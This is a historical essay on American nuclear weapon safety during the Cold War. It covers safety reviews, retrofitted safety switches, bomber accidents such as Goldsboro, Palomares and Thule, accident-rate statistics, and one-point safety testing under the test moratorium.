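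Some people at Sandia complained of "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing", but the weapons laboratories spent a year studying the criticisms and sent the AEC's chairman four reports with a plan for remedies. Cotter, who had advised the committee unofficially, took charge of Sandia's response. So although the people who signed the review were independent, some of its technical knowledge came from inside the laboratory it criticized.

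Less than two months after the Klee report, the Air Force had created a nuclear safety directorate next door to Sandia, where a group of officers began to study complete weapon systems, including the aircraft or missile, the crew and the procedures. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, argued that hardware alone could not make a weapon safe enough and that the group also had to consider crew discipline. According to Stevens, this idea led to the later screening of personnel and the rule that no one may do critical work on a nuclear weapon alone. The group issued thirteen reports in its first year.

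The agencies then argued for two years about who should judge weapon safety. Sandia's representative had been voting in the Air Force group, and Sandia's president wanted to keep the vote. Brigadier General Alfred Starbird, who headed the AEC's military division, thought the commission's people should only advise. Under the compromise of February 1960, an official from the AEC's Albuquerque office voted and Sandia served as technical adviser. Meanwhile, the Army proposed that the committees coordinating its weapons projects set up their own safety subcommittees. The Albuquerque office refused because the same body would then be both advancing a project and judging its safety.

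New technology explains much about these first reviews, which cannot have been a response to Sputnik because the Klee Committee finished six months before it launched. All the projects that the committee examined had sealed pits. In late 1956, before Quarles's visit, the AEC and the Defense Department had set up a joint board on storing the new weapons. Its advisers assumed that an accident would one day scatter plutonium, and they proposed a limit on how much could be stored together in the open. They set the limit so that if all the explosive in one group of weapons went off at once, a person 600 meters away, about the distance of a typical perimeter fence, would receive an expected lung dose of 15 rem (a unit of radiation exposure). The limit became a rule in mid-1958.

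The Federation of American Scientists' *acceptable nuclear risks* mentions an Army report from as early as 1955 on how much risk of an accidental detonation the military could accept. Sandia based a 1957 study on it. Weaver describes two early attempts to quantify this. The first started from the assumption that Americans would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended a maximum chance of one in 100,000 a year for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion and one in 125 a year for an atomic bomb. The second estimated the risk at one in ten million over the life of a weapon in storage. But for weapons loaded on aircraft, its figures implied a one-in-five chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion every decade, and near certainty for an atomic bomb.

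Given all this activity, somebody would probably have reviewed the new weapons even if Quarles had never returned to Sandia. But neither the Army's risk study nor the storage board's plutonium limit dealt with faults inside particular warheads. Dealing with those took a senior official who knew the electrical designs well enough to distrust them and had the rank to get an inquiry started within weeks. Quarles kept up the pressure after he became Deputy Secretary of Defense, and in July 1957 he asked the AEC how it could make future weapons safer.

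Rivalry also contributed to these reviews, but indirectly. It had helped introduce the sealed pit and the wooden bomb, and the W25 was built because the Air Force expected to fight off bombers. The period between the two acute phases was hardly quiet either, so it is hard to attribute the reviews to steady competition.

### A safety switch lost and another gained

After Sputnik, the warhead for the first American long-range missiles became a project of the highest national priority. Sandia and Los Alamos had been working on one design since 1956, but they replaced it with the W49, which used the nuclear parts of another weapon. Stevens recalls that nuclear tests had revealed safety problems in the first design and that it had been abandoned by early 1958. According to the Sandia history of the W49, the AEC formally cancelled the first design in July 1958 after comparing test results, as a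 halt to testing approached. Deployment schedules also influenced the decision, because the first squadrons of two shorter-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, were due in late 1958.

Robert Peurifoy, who was responsible for the W49's electrical system, committed to developing it in seven months. The original plan included an arming switch with a safe position. His team replaced the switch with a device that carried less technical risk, then dropped that device as unnecessary. They reasoned that the warhead would be inert until the missile sent it arming signals, which would happen only in flight, after a launch that nobody could call back.

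The argument applied to a warhead inside a working missile, but not to one that technicians were moving or testing separately. In January 1958 Stevens, who had joined Sandia the previous May, presented the design to the Air Force study group. The group warned that anyone with the right knowledge could sabotage the warhead and that its main protection was physical security, a warning that became standard. Peurifoy did not want to rely on guards where he could improve the design. The kind of switch that Cotter had been advocating since 1955 was then under development for a bomb, and Peurifoy had Stevens obtain a prototype and fit a pair of the switches into the W49.

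Engineers came to call this switch an environmental sensing device. It was mainly meant to guard against mistakes by friendly troops. Stevens suspects that John Foster, a senior physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory and a skiing companion of Cotter's, influenced its development. Foster had seen a technician at a military site apparently making an unauthorized check on a warhead.

The Army's objection was about reliability. Its engineers at Picatinny Arsenal designed the equipment that connected the warhead to the Jupiter missile, and one of their project officers, Captain Samuel Skemp, warned that a switch designed to close during re-entry might interfere with that equipment at the critical moment. Sandia's designers thought the schedule was too tight for a dispute, so they turned the device around to respond to the launch instead. The Army still saw no need for it. According to Stevens,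 the device was kept because the Air Force study group endorsed it.

The earliest W49 warheads spent about a year in the stockpile without the sensing device. In July 1958 Sandia told the AEC that even the bare minimum of flight tests would not be complete until late in the year, and that it would approve the warhead for deployment on an emergency-capability basis. The first W49s entered the stockpile in September. The Defense Department required the device on 21 October, and a crash retrofit followed. Stevens says the Air Force was to have the conversion kits by August 1959, while Sandia's history dates the first converted warheads to October.

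The same crisis thus led to the removal of one safety feature and the addition of another, but in different ways. The seven-month deadline gave the designers a strong reason to leave out anything they could argue was unnecessary. The replacement depended on work that began before Sputnik. Cotter had proposed the switch in 1955, and the Air Force had started its reviews in the spring of 1957. Without the study group, Peurifoy might have had no reason to look at the design again. The crisis may have helped by making a crash retrofit seem normal, and perhaps affordable.

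Safety could also have recovered because the panic was fading. Albert Wohlstetter wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (November 1958) that the first shock of Sputnik "has almost dissipated" and had left only a slight increase in bomber and missile production. If so, the October 1958 requirement and the 1959 retrofit came during a lull. But Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, wanted to persuade readers that the country had become complacent. And Peurifoy had reacted in the first months after Sputnik, when the pressure was greatest.

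### From one warhead to a national rule

Fred Iklé (1958), another RAND researcher, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. Stevens credits the report with drawing national attention to the danger. The locks were later built as permissive action links (PALs), which keep a weapon from being used without a code from higher authority. The report cannot have inspired the W49's sensing device, however, because it came out on 15 October 1958, five months after Sandia had begun designing the device. Iklé had visited Sandia and looked at its hardware, and he and Sandia probably influenced each other.

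The AEC's answer to Quarles appeared in February 1959. Its main author, Carl Carlson of Sandia, began by reviewing past accidents and found that nobody fully understood what had happened in them, and that Sandia had no reliable way of hearing about new ones. That complaint helped bring about a joint center for coordinating accident response, which opened in 1958. Carlson concluded that the electrical systems of weapons and aircraft offered the best opportunities for improving safety.

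The laboratories took about a year to agree on this. Livermore preferred mechanical safety devices inside the nuclear part of the weapon. One of its physicists had designed the first of these in a hurry, and inspectors later found a serious flaw that could make it fail. The repair was expensive, and the Navy did not forgive the laboratories for some time. So the services had some reason to fear that safety devices would make weapons less reliable, at least when designers rushed the devices. Carlson resigned in frustration with Livermore, though he later returned to Sandia.

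Several of his recommendations needed money from the armed services. Sandia, for instance, had redesigned the bombers' weapon control panel because it thought a crew could arm a bomb too easily. According to Stevens, the services declined to pay for the change, although he also records that Strategic Air Command's bombers received the new panel in 1958. A second cockpit switch, which required another crew member to confirm a bomb's release, followed in 1959.

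Sandia meanwhile expanded the W49 retrofit into a multimillion-dollar program to put sensing devices or similar protection in all warheads bound for Europe. Stevens became its coordinator in May 1959 and was astonished by the resistance among his own colleagues. Project leaders resented management telling them what to put in their warheads, and some found it awkward to explain to the services why a finished weapon needed a safety improvement. The engineers' nickname for the devices, "goofproofers", made matters worse, and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

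To save money, the laboratory chose to develop a single device for most of the stockpile. This was risky because the device had to be very small and manufacturers struggled to make it precisely enough. Stevens links the invention of the clean room, by Sandia's Willis Whitfield, to this effort. He also notes that Sandia had built and demonstrated such hardware well before any military customer asked for it. The demand for the devices came largely from engineers and reviewers, although the rivalry led to the warheads being built and determined where they would go.

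By June 1960 the Air Force group had completed about seventy studies or reviews. Its pace had roughly doubled since the first year, through the height of the missile race, though partly because it had more new weapons to examine. On 10 June the Defense Department extended the practice to all the services in Directive 5030.15. The directive's four standards required every nuclear weapon system to include "positive measures" to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, prevent deliberate arming or launch without orders, prevent arming or launch by mistake, and keep the weapon physically secure. The president had to approve the safety rules for each system.

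The stated goal was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". Stevens reads this as favoring safety and says officials did too. A commander could equally well cite the words "operational requirements", which let military needs limit how much safety was possible. An earlier Air Force text had referred to balancing "required" safety against "desired" readiness, which put the burden more clearly on those who wanted readiness.

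Starbird reportedly made the directive's most practical addition. Until then, the reviewers had studied a weapon system before it entered service, working largely from plans. Starbird insisted that they also visit it after deployment, when the crews had settled into their actual procedures.

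## Bombers on alert and the record of accidents

Starbird had good reason to send reviewers to the bases. By 1960, fear of a surprise attack had changed how crews handled their weapons each day, and the agencies responsible for safety had not always heard about the changes. Strategic Air Command had put part of its bomber fleet on ground alert, and it later kept some bombers in the air at all times. Both practices moved hydrogen bombs from storage bunkers onto aircraft, exposing the bombs to the risk of a crash.

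### Alert before review

The first bombs on ground alert still had separate cores, which crews left in the bombs' insertion mechanisms. According to Stevens, the AEC learned of this only when reliability problems appeared, which happened because the cores gave off heat and holding them for long periods harmed the mechanisms. The Air Force's safety study group was examining only the new sealed-pit bombs. The nuclear parts of the bombs on alert fell short of the safety level considered acceptable in peacetime, and the bombs' electrical systems had not received the scrutiny that followed the Klee report. To remedy this, Sandia added environmental sensing devices to the insertion mechanism's circuits.

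The bombs were the same as before, but a change in readiness exposed them to hazards their designers had not planned for, and nobody told the people who could have judged those hazards.

Practicing for alert was also risky. In January 1958 a B-47 bomber at an overseas base was simulating a takeoff during an alert exercise when a wheel casting failed and a fuel tank ruptured. According to the official account, reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), the bomb on board was "in strike configuration" and the aircraft burned for seven hours. The bomb's explosive did not detonate, but the fire left some contamination. The Air Force temporarily suspended such exercises and checked its B-47 wheels for defects.

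The Air Force went further with airborne alert, which it tried for three months from a base in Maine in late 1958. From 1961, armed B-52s flew continuous patrols toward the Arctic and the Mediterranean. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* explains that bombers were kept in the air so that an attack could not destroy them on the ground. The drawback was that crews had to make long flights with hydrogen bombs on board and refuel from tankers in mid-air.

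### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up and its two bombs fell out. Three of the eight crew died. One bomb came down by parachute with little damage, and the other fell free and broke apart. A part containing uranium sank so deep into waterlogged farmland that searchers gave up after digging to fifty feet. The Air Force bought the right to forbid digging there.

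Sources disagree about how close the parachuted bomb came to exploding. In a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes, Sandia engineer Parker Jones counted four safety mechanisms, three of which had failed to protect the bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts six, of which five failed. In both accounts, one switch still worked. Robert McNamara, then the new Secretary of Defense, later said that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". *DoD nuclear mishaps*, Reese's training text for military medical staff, treats the same accident as a success because safety devices prevented the bomb from arming.

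Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made this type of bomb respond better in such a crash. The modification came out of the laboratory's reviews after the Klee report of 1957, and by January 1961 a kit was in the supply pipeline for the Air Force to install. After the crash, the Air Force took all bombs of this type off deployment until technicians had fitted the kit. This happened in the middle of an acute race, so the program could evidently spare the bombs for a while. Stevens does not say why installation had taken so long, but he says that, as far as he knew, nobody had the job of checking whether safety retrofits reached the weapons on time.

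The crash led to a prompt repair of one bomb type but did little to change how engineers thought about accidents. Stevens writes that it took about six more years for weapon designers to fully appreciate the danger of severe accidents to weapons on alert. In January 1964 another B-52 broke up, near Cumberland, Maryland, and that December a B-58 bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana during a taxi exercise and burned. Stevens recalls no particular concern among Sandia's weapon developers about what the Indiana accident had done to the bombs.

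On 17 January 1966 a B-52 and its tanker collided during refuelling above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven of the eleven men on board the two aircraft. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs detonated on impact and scattered plutonium. Searchers found a third bomb on land, but the fourth lay on the seabed until April. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation while Spanish officials monitored the work.

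The Air Force then asked a committee under Edward Teller how to reduce the risk further. The committee mainly recommended a mechanical safety feature inside the nuclear part of the weapon, which the Air Force was to retrofit to every bomb if it proved feasible. Jack Howard, a Sandia director who had led the Pentagon's part in the recovery, warned Teller against the resulting proposal because it would mix safety with use control. The committee also asked for better instruments to detect plutonium. The Air Force's instrument program apparently came to nothing, but an instrument the AEC had paid for became the national standard.

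After Palomares the Air Force flew fewer airborne alert missions. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of a bomber on one of the remaining flights, and the crew abandoned the aircraft near Thule air base in Greenland. One man died. The bomber hit the sea ice, and the conventional explosive in its four bombs detonated, spreading plutonium over the ice. The cleanup took four months. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the crash, and within weeks the Pentagon issued numerical safety standards that officials had been discussing since 1967.

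The Department of Defense's official accident list, *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, gives three reasons for ending these flights: the accidents, the rising cost, and long-range missiles that could survive an attack and strike quickly. The missiles, a product of the race with the Soviet Union, made the patrols less valuable, so the Air Force could give up a dangerous practice without losing its ability to retaliate.

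*Not Your Grandfather's Nukes*, an article by the Air Force educator Kurtz, credits Goldsboro and an accidental bomb drop in 1958 with a "safety renaissance" in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The dates do not fit well, since the Klee review and the Air Force study group began in 1957, before either accident. The larger changes followed Palomares and Thule. As far as the public evidence shows, the bombs there came less close to a nuclear explosion than at Goldsboro, but they contaminated allied territory in full view of the press. The program seems to have responded more to embarrassment than to how close a bomb came to a nuclear explosion.

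### The official accidents, by phase

The Pentagon lists 32 accidents from 1950 to 1980. Its definition of an accident includes fires, detonations of conventional explosive, contamination, lost or jettisoned weapons, and hazards to the public. The rates below use the official stockpile total for each year, with 1957 split at the start of October.

| Period | Rivalry | Accidents | Per year | Per 1,000 weapons per year |
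|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–55 | Acute race | 5 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| January 1956–September 1957 | Between phases | 4 | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| October 1957–1962 | Acute race | 13 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| 1963–68 | Steady competition, airborne alert until January 1968 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| 1969–79 | Steady competition, ground alert only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1980 | Renewed build-up | 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The annual accident rate was highest after Sputnik, at nearly five times the average for 1963–79, but its margin over the preceding period is too small to be meaningful. A B-47 crashed in Florida on 11 October 1957, a week after Sputnik's launch, on a deployment that may have been unrelated to it. If that one accident were counted in the earlier period, the earlier rate would be the higher of the two.

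The accident rate per weapon fell in every period until 1980, whether rivalry was acute or steady. The only accident in 1980 is hard to attribute to international tension, because it began when a repairman dropped a wrench socket in an Arkansas missile silo.

Within the second acute phase, accidents also did not increase during the crises. Ten of the thirteen happened before 1960 and only three in 1960–62, when the share of bombers on ground alert rose to half and the Berlin and Cuban crises took place. All five accidents in 1958 involved the B-47, so the type of aircraft may explain part of the earlier cluster. The official list shows accidents becoming less frequent, with fifteen in 1956–60 and eleven in the next eight years, although Weaver writes that they continued "with increasing frequency" as bombers flew around the clock in the 1960s.

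A rate per alert flight would be more informative, but the official summaries do not give the number of flights. As a rough illustration, suppose that a dozen bombers took off on airborne alert every day from 1961 until Thule, or about 31,000 flights. If only the accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule count, the rate is about one per 10,000 flights. A crew might accept that risk on any given day, but at a dozen flights a day, a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs would be lost every two or three years.

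### How the counting distorts the rates

The Pentagon's first list, in 1968, had 17 accidents. The number rose to 27 by 1977 and 32 by the early 1980s, according to Maggelet and Oskins (2014) in *How Many Broken Arrows?*. They point out that even the longest list omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, at least two of which the Pentagon had announced at the time. The launches may have been left out because they were part of nuclear tests, and the Pentagon described the list as covering operational weapons. Including them would raise the rate for the second acute phase from 2.5 to 3.2 accidents a year.

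The Pentagon's definition of an accident excluded some frightening events because nothing burned or broke. In 1962, for example, technicians unloaded four bombs from an aircraft that had been standing alert overseas and found their safety switches in the armed position. A seven-month investigation, which Stevens says he had to step in to support, traced the cause to a loose nut in the aircraft's wiring.

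A wider count that includes such lesser incidents gives about twenty events for 1958 instead of five. It also shows almost no improvement under steady competition, with an American rate of 0.20 events per thousand weapons a year in the 1960s and 0.18 in the 1970s. The official list, by contrast, drops to zero after 1968. Either severe accidents became rarer while small mishaps continued, or crews became more willing to report small mishaps, but the counts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

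Secrecy affects the record of the early years most. The list contains five accidents in 1950 and none from 1951 to 1955, although the stockpile grew eightfold over that period. Its compilers concede that reporting rules varied among the services and that an early accident could be missing, though they think this unlikely. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, an internal compilation from the late 1960s, runs to about 225 pages in the copy that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists posted in 2023. Concern about publicity could also affect safety at crash sites. Stevens recalls that after the Cumberland crash the Air Force prepared to haul the bombs away quickly with heavy equipment to reduce press coverage. Dan Buchly, a Sandia engineer, objected because nobody yet knew the bombs' condition, and the AEC's stand led to a more careful removal.

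The number of weapons is also a poor measure of exposure. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 accidents, and a bomb in storage could not fall from an aircraft. As the stockpile grew, the accident rate per weapon could decline simply because more weapons stayed in storage.

### Did more weapons mean more accidents?

The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group critical of the arms build-up, warned in 1981 that accident risk would rise as the number of weapons grew during the 1980s. Somebody has to move, inspect and repair each additional weapon, and any of these jobs can go wrong. The forecast was never properly tested because the American stockpile shrank slightly over the decade.

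Defenders of a large arsenal reply that accidents have not risen with the number of weapons. The United States had a combined total of five accidents and incidents in 1950, when it had roughly 300 weapons, and the same total in 1964, with roughly 29,000, and in 1982, with roughly 23,000. Britain had fewer events in the 1970s, when its arsenal was largest, than in the 1980s. In the 1960s it averaged 4.8 events a year per thousand warheads, compared with 0.2 for the United States. The usual causes were vehicles and human error, and the warheads themselves did not malfunction.

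These figures show that a year's accidents cannot be predicted from the size of the stockpile, but they do not show that extra weapons are harmless. Designs, aircraft and procedures all changed between 1950 and 1982, and any of those changes could have hidden the effect of stockpile size. The British comparison is weaker still, because it is based on dividing the number of brake failures on transport lorries by a few hundred warheads. If accidents rose in exact proportion to weapons, the rate per weapon would be the same in large and small arsenals, so some defenders are wrong to argue that a small arsenal should have a lower rate if numbers mattered.

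The record supports the narrower claim that, with the same bombs and procedures, more flights carrying them mean more chances of a crash. A larger stockpile adds to the danger mainly when the extra weapons are put on alert or transported.

Failures have also occurred in calm periods and with smaller arsenals. In August 2007 an Air Force crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and for 36 hours nobody in the service realized they were missing. A task force under the former defense secretary James Schlesinger blamed senior officers for devaluing nuclear work after the Cold War. In that case, the absence of a pressing rival seems to have made the program less attentive to safety.

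### Sagan on crisis operations

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American alerts and tested two theories of how organizations handle dangerous technology. In the optimistic theory, backup systems, training and a strong safety culture can make accidents extremely rare. In the pessimistic theory, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, when a system is complicated and its parts affect one another quickly, small failures will sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Backups can make this worse by adding complexity and encouraging people to take more risks. Sagan found that the nuclear record fitted the pessimistic theory better.

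He treats a crisis as a source of hazards in its own right. During a high alert, people and equipment operate in arrangements that have seldom been practised, just when commanders are most inclined to believe that an attack has begun. Organizations also have reasons to keep their near misses quiet, which makes it harder to learn from them.

One of Sagan's examples comes from 28 October 1962, near the end of the most dangerous part of the Cuban missile crisis. Just before nine in the morning, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile that would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. Overlapping radars that should have checked the report were not working, and the office that normally warned the operators about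 passing satellites had been reassigned because of the crisis. The air defense command learned the report was false when no explosion followed.

This was a danger of mistaken retaliation, separate from nuclear detonation safety, but it illustrates the mechanism well. The crisis had created a hurried new task and removed an ordinary check. Such mistakes could also happen without a crisis. In November 1979, during steady competition, a technician put a training tape into a live warning computer, and missile crews went to their highest alert before officials recognized the error.

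No accident on the official list happened in 1962, despite the four-week alert that autumn, but this is only weak evidence against Sagan's argument. At the average rate for that phase, the expected number of accidents in four weeks was only 0.2. Even if the crisis had made accidents five times as likely, the chance of having none during the alert would still have been about 40 percent.

### How much a clean record proves

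The strongest evidence on the optimists' side is that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. The official list emphasizes this because the crashes put "very severe stresses" on the bombs. In the late 1950s, according to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the probability of such an explosion a "negligible factor". Kurtz adds that the old accidents involved obsolete designs and that there have been none since the Cold War. But bombers also came off alert in 1991, so the lack of accidents since then reflects less exposure as well as better weapons.

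The accidents provide little statistical evidence of how safe the bombs were. In at least twelve of the 32, the bombs had no core in place or there was no bomb on board, so a nuclear explosion was impossible regardless of the safety devices. That leaves at most twenty relevant accidents. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a better than one-in-three chance of none in all twenty. At the 95 percent confidence level, the absence of a nuclear explosion rules out only an average risk above about 14 percent per accident. Some crashes involved several bombs, which adds a little evidence, but bombs in the same wreck are not independent trials. To confirm the later standard of one in a million this way, the Air Force would have needed about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

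The record therefore shows that these bombs were not likely to explode whenever an aircraft crashed, but it is too limited to distinguish a risk of one in thirty from one in a million. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* recommends studying close calls for this reason, since they show how an event could have happened even when it never did. He also warns that the people involved have strong incentives to hide close calls, so there are presumably more than the known cases.

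By that approach, the state of the bomb at Goldsboro is more informative than the fact that it did not explode. The last protection against a nuclear explosion was a single switch, and Jones noted that bombs had flown with such switches armed because of short circuits or human error.

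## Nuclear tests for safety, and the effect of test bans

In the crashes at Palomares and Thule, the bombs' conventional explosive detonated, and after that no switch could help. Protection then depended on one-point safety, the requirement that such a detonation give almost no nuclear yield. In the 1950s engineers could not reliably calculate whether a design met this requirement, so they had to find out with a nuclear test. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958 and again in 1992.

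### From a worry to a design requirement

The problem hardly arose with the earliest bombs, because crews kept the core apart from the explosive. It became pressing in 1955 and 1956, when Los Alamos developed a new generation of compact warheads. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), an unclassified Los Alamos history, keeping the parts separate was now difficult and sometimes impossible, and it conflicted with the demand for smaller, lighter weapons. Designers set out to make the fully assembled weapon safe instead.

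The idea came from inside Los Alamos National Laboratory, but accounts differ on who thought of it. The laboratory's *75 Years of Weapons Advances* (2019) traces it to the physicist Harold Agnew, who saw how casually airmen handled nuclear weapons at an Air Force base and wondered whether a dropped bomb could produce a nuclear yield. Stevens credits Duncan MacDougall and his colleague Gene Eyster. Agnew may have raised the concern, and MacDougall and Eyster may have turned it into a requirement.

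The first tests devoted to one-point safety were Project 56, a series in Nevada in the winter of 1955–56. Project 58 followed, and the laboratories then made safety tests part of their ordinary series. More than a third of the 29 Los Alamos tests of the new designs in the 1955, 1956 and 1957 series were safety tests, and bad results often led to further development tests.

President Eisenhower had announced that American nuclear testing would stop on 31 October 1958. With only weeks left, and a year after Sputnik, the laboratories spent their last Nevada series almost entirely on one-point safety. They could do this because they had put performance first, and earlier tests had already shown that several of the designs worked at full power. Four of the weapons entered service that same year. In the safety tests, some designs seemed to pass and others failed, and nobody yet understood why.

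### Four weapons in doubt

The Soviet Union joined the moratorium after two more tests in November. Both countries had paused testing, but they went on deploying weapons. The American stockpile gained seven new designs and lost one during the moratorium, according to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987).

In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reexamined the puzzling results. They warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, "may not be one-point safe". The earlier tests had not covered the worst case. The warning cast doubt on all four systems that had become operational in 1958.

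The military reacted at once, halting production of some weapons and severely restricting how crews could handle them. Miller and colleagues name one of the four, the B28 hydrogen bomb. Strategic Air Command suspended its B28 missions in Europe "at a time of high international tension". Commanders in an acute race were willing to give up some readiness for safety, at least when the warning came from the bomb's designers. Miller and colleagues worked at Livermore and argued for continued testing, so they had a motive to stress the disruption, but Thorn and Westervelt describe the same response.

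Thorn and Westervelt saw only two responsible options. One was to redesign the weapons, which seemed to require tests that the moratorium ruled out. The other was to add mechanical safety devices, which designers disliked and which would not fit some of the weapons. Thorn and Westervelt did not include retiring the weapons until testing resumed. Los Alamos avoided this choice by proposing experiments that would release so little nuclear energy that the government could treat them as laboratory work.

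Los Alamos proposed the experiments on 26 August 1959. Its director, Norris Bradbury, wrote that his staff had to be confident that the work was honest and consistent with national policy, and that the president understood its full implications. Eisenhower decided in September to go ahead, without an immediate announcement. In December the AEC's chairman, John McCone, assured him that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. On 29 December Eisenhower said publicly that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue during the test suspension. Two days later Los Alamos received word that he had approved the series and that this kind of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

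The first experiment was on 12 January 1960, and by 1 April the scientists had answered the most urgent questions. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, and Livermore a smaller number in Nevada. The largest released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of explosive. Officials had a statement ready in case the work became known, but hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, published his memoir in 1976. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory article, the work was supposedly done next to the town so that designers would not be tempted to increase the yields.

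Eisenhower was evidently unwilling either to break the moratorium for the sake of safety or to do without the weapons. The experiments let him keep both, but required secrecy. About seven months passed between the warning and the first experiment, and the suspect weapons stayed in the stockpile under restrictions. Herbert Scoville, a well-known opponent of nuclear testing, later agreed that the experiments had not been bomb tests. When the Carter administration was negotiating a complete test ban in the late 1970s, it decided that similar experiments should remain legal up to 100 pounds.

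The experiments could show that a weapon was unsafe, but not that a safer version would still work. By luck, a safer variant of the B28 had already had a full nuclear test before the moratorium, so technicians could retrofit the bombs. Thorn and Westervelt write that without the change, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion at Palomares would have been more than a thousand times greater. If the modified bombs only just met the later standard of one in a million, the old ones would have had a chance of more than one in a thousand. Another weapon, then close to production, had to wait until well after testing resumed in late 1961 because Los Alamos could specify a safe design but could not confirm its yield.

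Thorn and Westervelt, writing in 1987 when a test ban was again in dispute, conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" when it cannot test. Their evidence fits at least as well with the explanation that the trouble came from deploying weapons too soon. The program had fielded four weapons before it understood how they would behave in an accident, and it kept adding new designs after it could no longer test them. By the end of 1961, four of the 24 designs in the stockpile had problems that only nuclear tests could resolve. If deployment had paused along with testing, far fewer weapons would have been a concern.

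### The Polaris warhead

Livermore chose a mechanical safety device for the W47, the warhead of the Navy's Polaris missile, which was the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines. Miller and colleagues write that Livermore had not managed to make the W47 one-point safe by design before the moratorium, and then could not run the tests it needed. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960.

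Corrosion later kept the device from working properly in many of the warheads inspectors sampled. Miller and colleagues write that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds, though they give no percentage, and that the number was growing as the warheads aged. Engineers found no practical repair, so Livermore replaced the warhead's whole nuclear first stage with one known to be one-point safe. It needed a nuclear test to certify the result.

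This is almost certainly the hurried Livermore device in Stevens's history, whose expensive repair the Navy long resented. Stevens blames haste, while Miller and colleagues blame the moratorium and add that similar devices had already worked well in other weapons. Both causes probably mattered. The moratorium ruled out the better solution, and the missile schedule left little time to learn how the substitute would age. Polaris was not delayed, unlike the Los Alamos weapon that could not be proved safe.

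The W47 is also unusual among rushed weapons because the rush harmed its reliability rather than its safety. A warhead with a stuck safety device was safe to handle but useless to the Navy. A search limited to accidents would miss this effect of the race, which for some years undermined a missile force that was supposed to guarantee retaliation.

Safety changes often required nuclear tests. In 1959 two explosions at Los Alamos killed six people and revealed that the conventional explosive in the W52 warhead was dangerously sensitive. Los Alamos had to change the explosive when the warhead was nearly ready for production, and the W52 later needed nuclear testing. Miller and colleagues list fifteen weapon systems that required nuclear tests after deployment to identify or fix a problem. Nine had a safety problem, which in seven cases concerned one-point safety.

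### The rule of 1968

One-point safety was given a numerical standard in 1968, soon after the Thule crash. Kidder's *Report to Congress* (1991) states that if a warhead's explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a yield above the four-pound limit must be less than one in a million. The warhead must meet this standard by its design, without help from a mechanical device.

Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, thought officials should reconsider the second condition, although it was understandable after the trouble with the W47. A mechanical device can also protect a warhead in accidents more complicated than a detonation at one point, so a design that passed the rule without one could be less safe than a design that relied on one. The condition also tied safety more closely to testing. According to Kidder, computer models still could not certify a design's one-point safety in 1991,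 so designers still relied on nuclear tests.

The United States adopted this rule during steady competition, when it could test underground as often as it wished and faced no crisis deadline. But the accidents at Palomares and Thule explain the timing better than the state of the rivalry does.

### Safety as an argument against a test ban

*Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel, describes how the main American argument against a complete test ban changed over thirty years. From about 1961 to 1978, opponents said that the Soviet Union could hide its tests. Once the Carter administration seemed likely to solve that problem, they said that warheads would become unreliable without testing. In 1990, as the Cold War ended, safety became the weapons laboratories' leading argument. Von Hippel hoped for a ban, and his account could make a reader suspect that the laboratories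 would have used any argument that worked.

The dispute over reliability had already divided Livermore. In 1987 Miller and colleagues told Congress that a third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment. Kidder answered in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* that this history had "little if any relevance" to the stockpile of 1987. He had a good case on one-point safety, because most of the examples were weapons from the years around the moratorium. But Miller and colleagues had one recent example, a weapon they could not name in public, which had needed a nuclear test to remove a new one-point concern.

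It is unclear how much of the testing in these years was for safety. *Postwar World*, a Los Alamos history page, says many of the tests in the 1980s and early 1990s were safety tests of stockpile weapons, but gives no count. Miller and colleagues mention that most of the extra money for nuclear testing at Livermore since 1980 had gone to directed-energy weapons for President Reagan's missile defense program.

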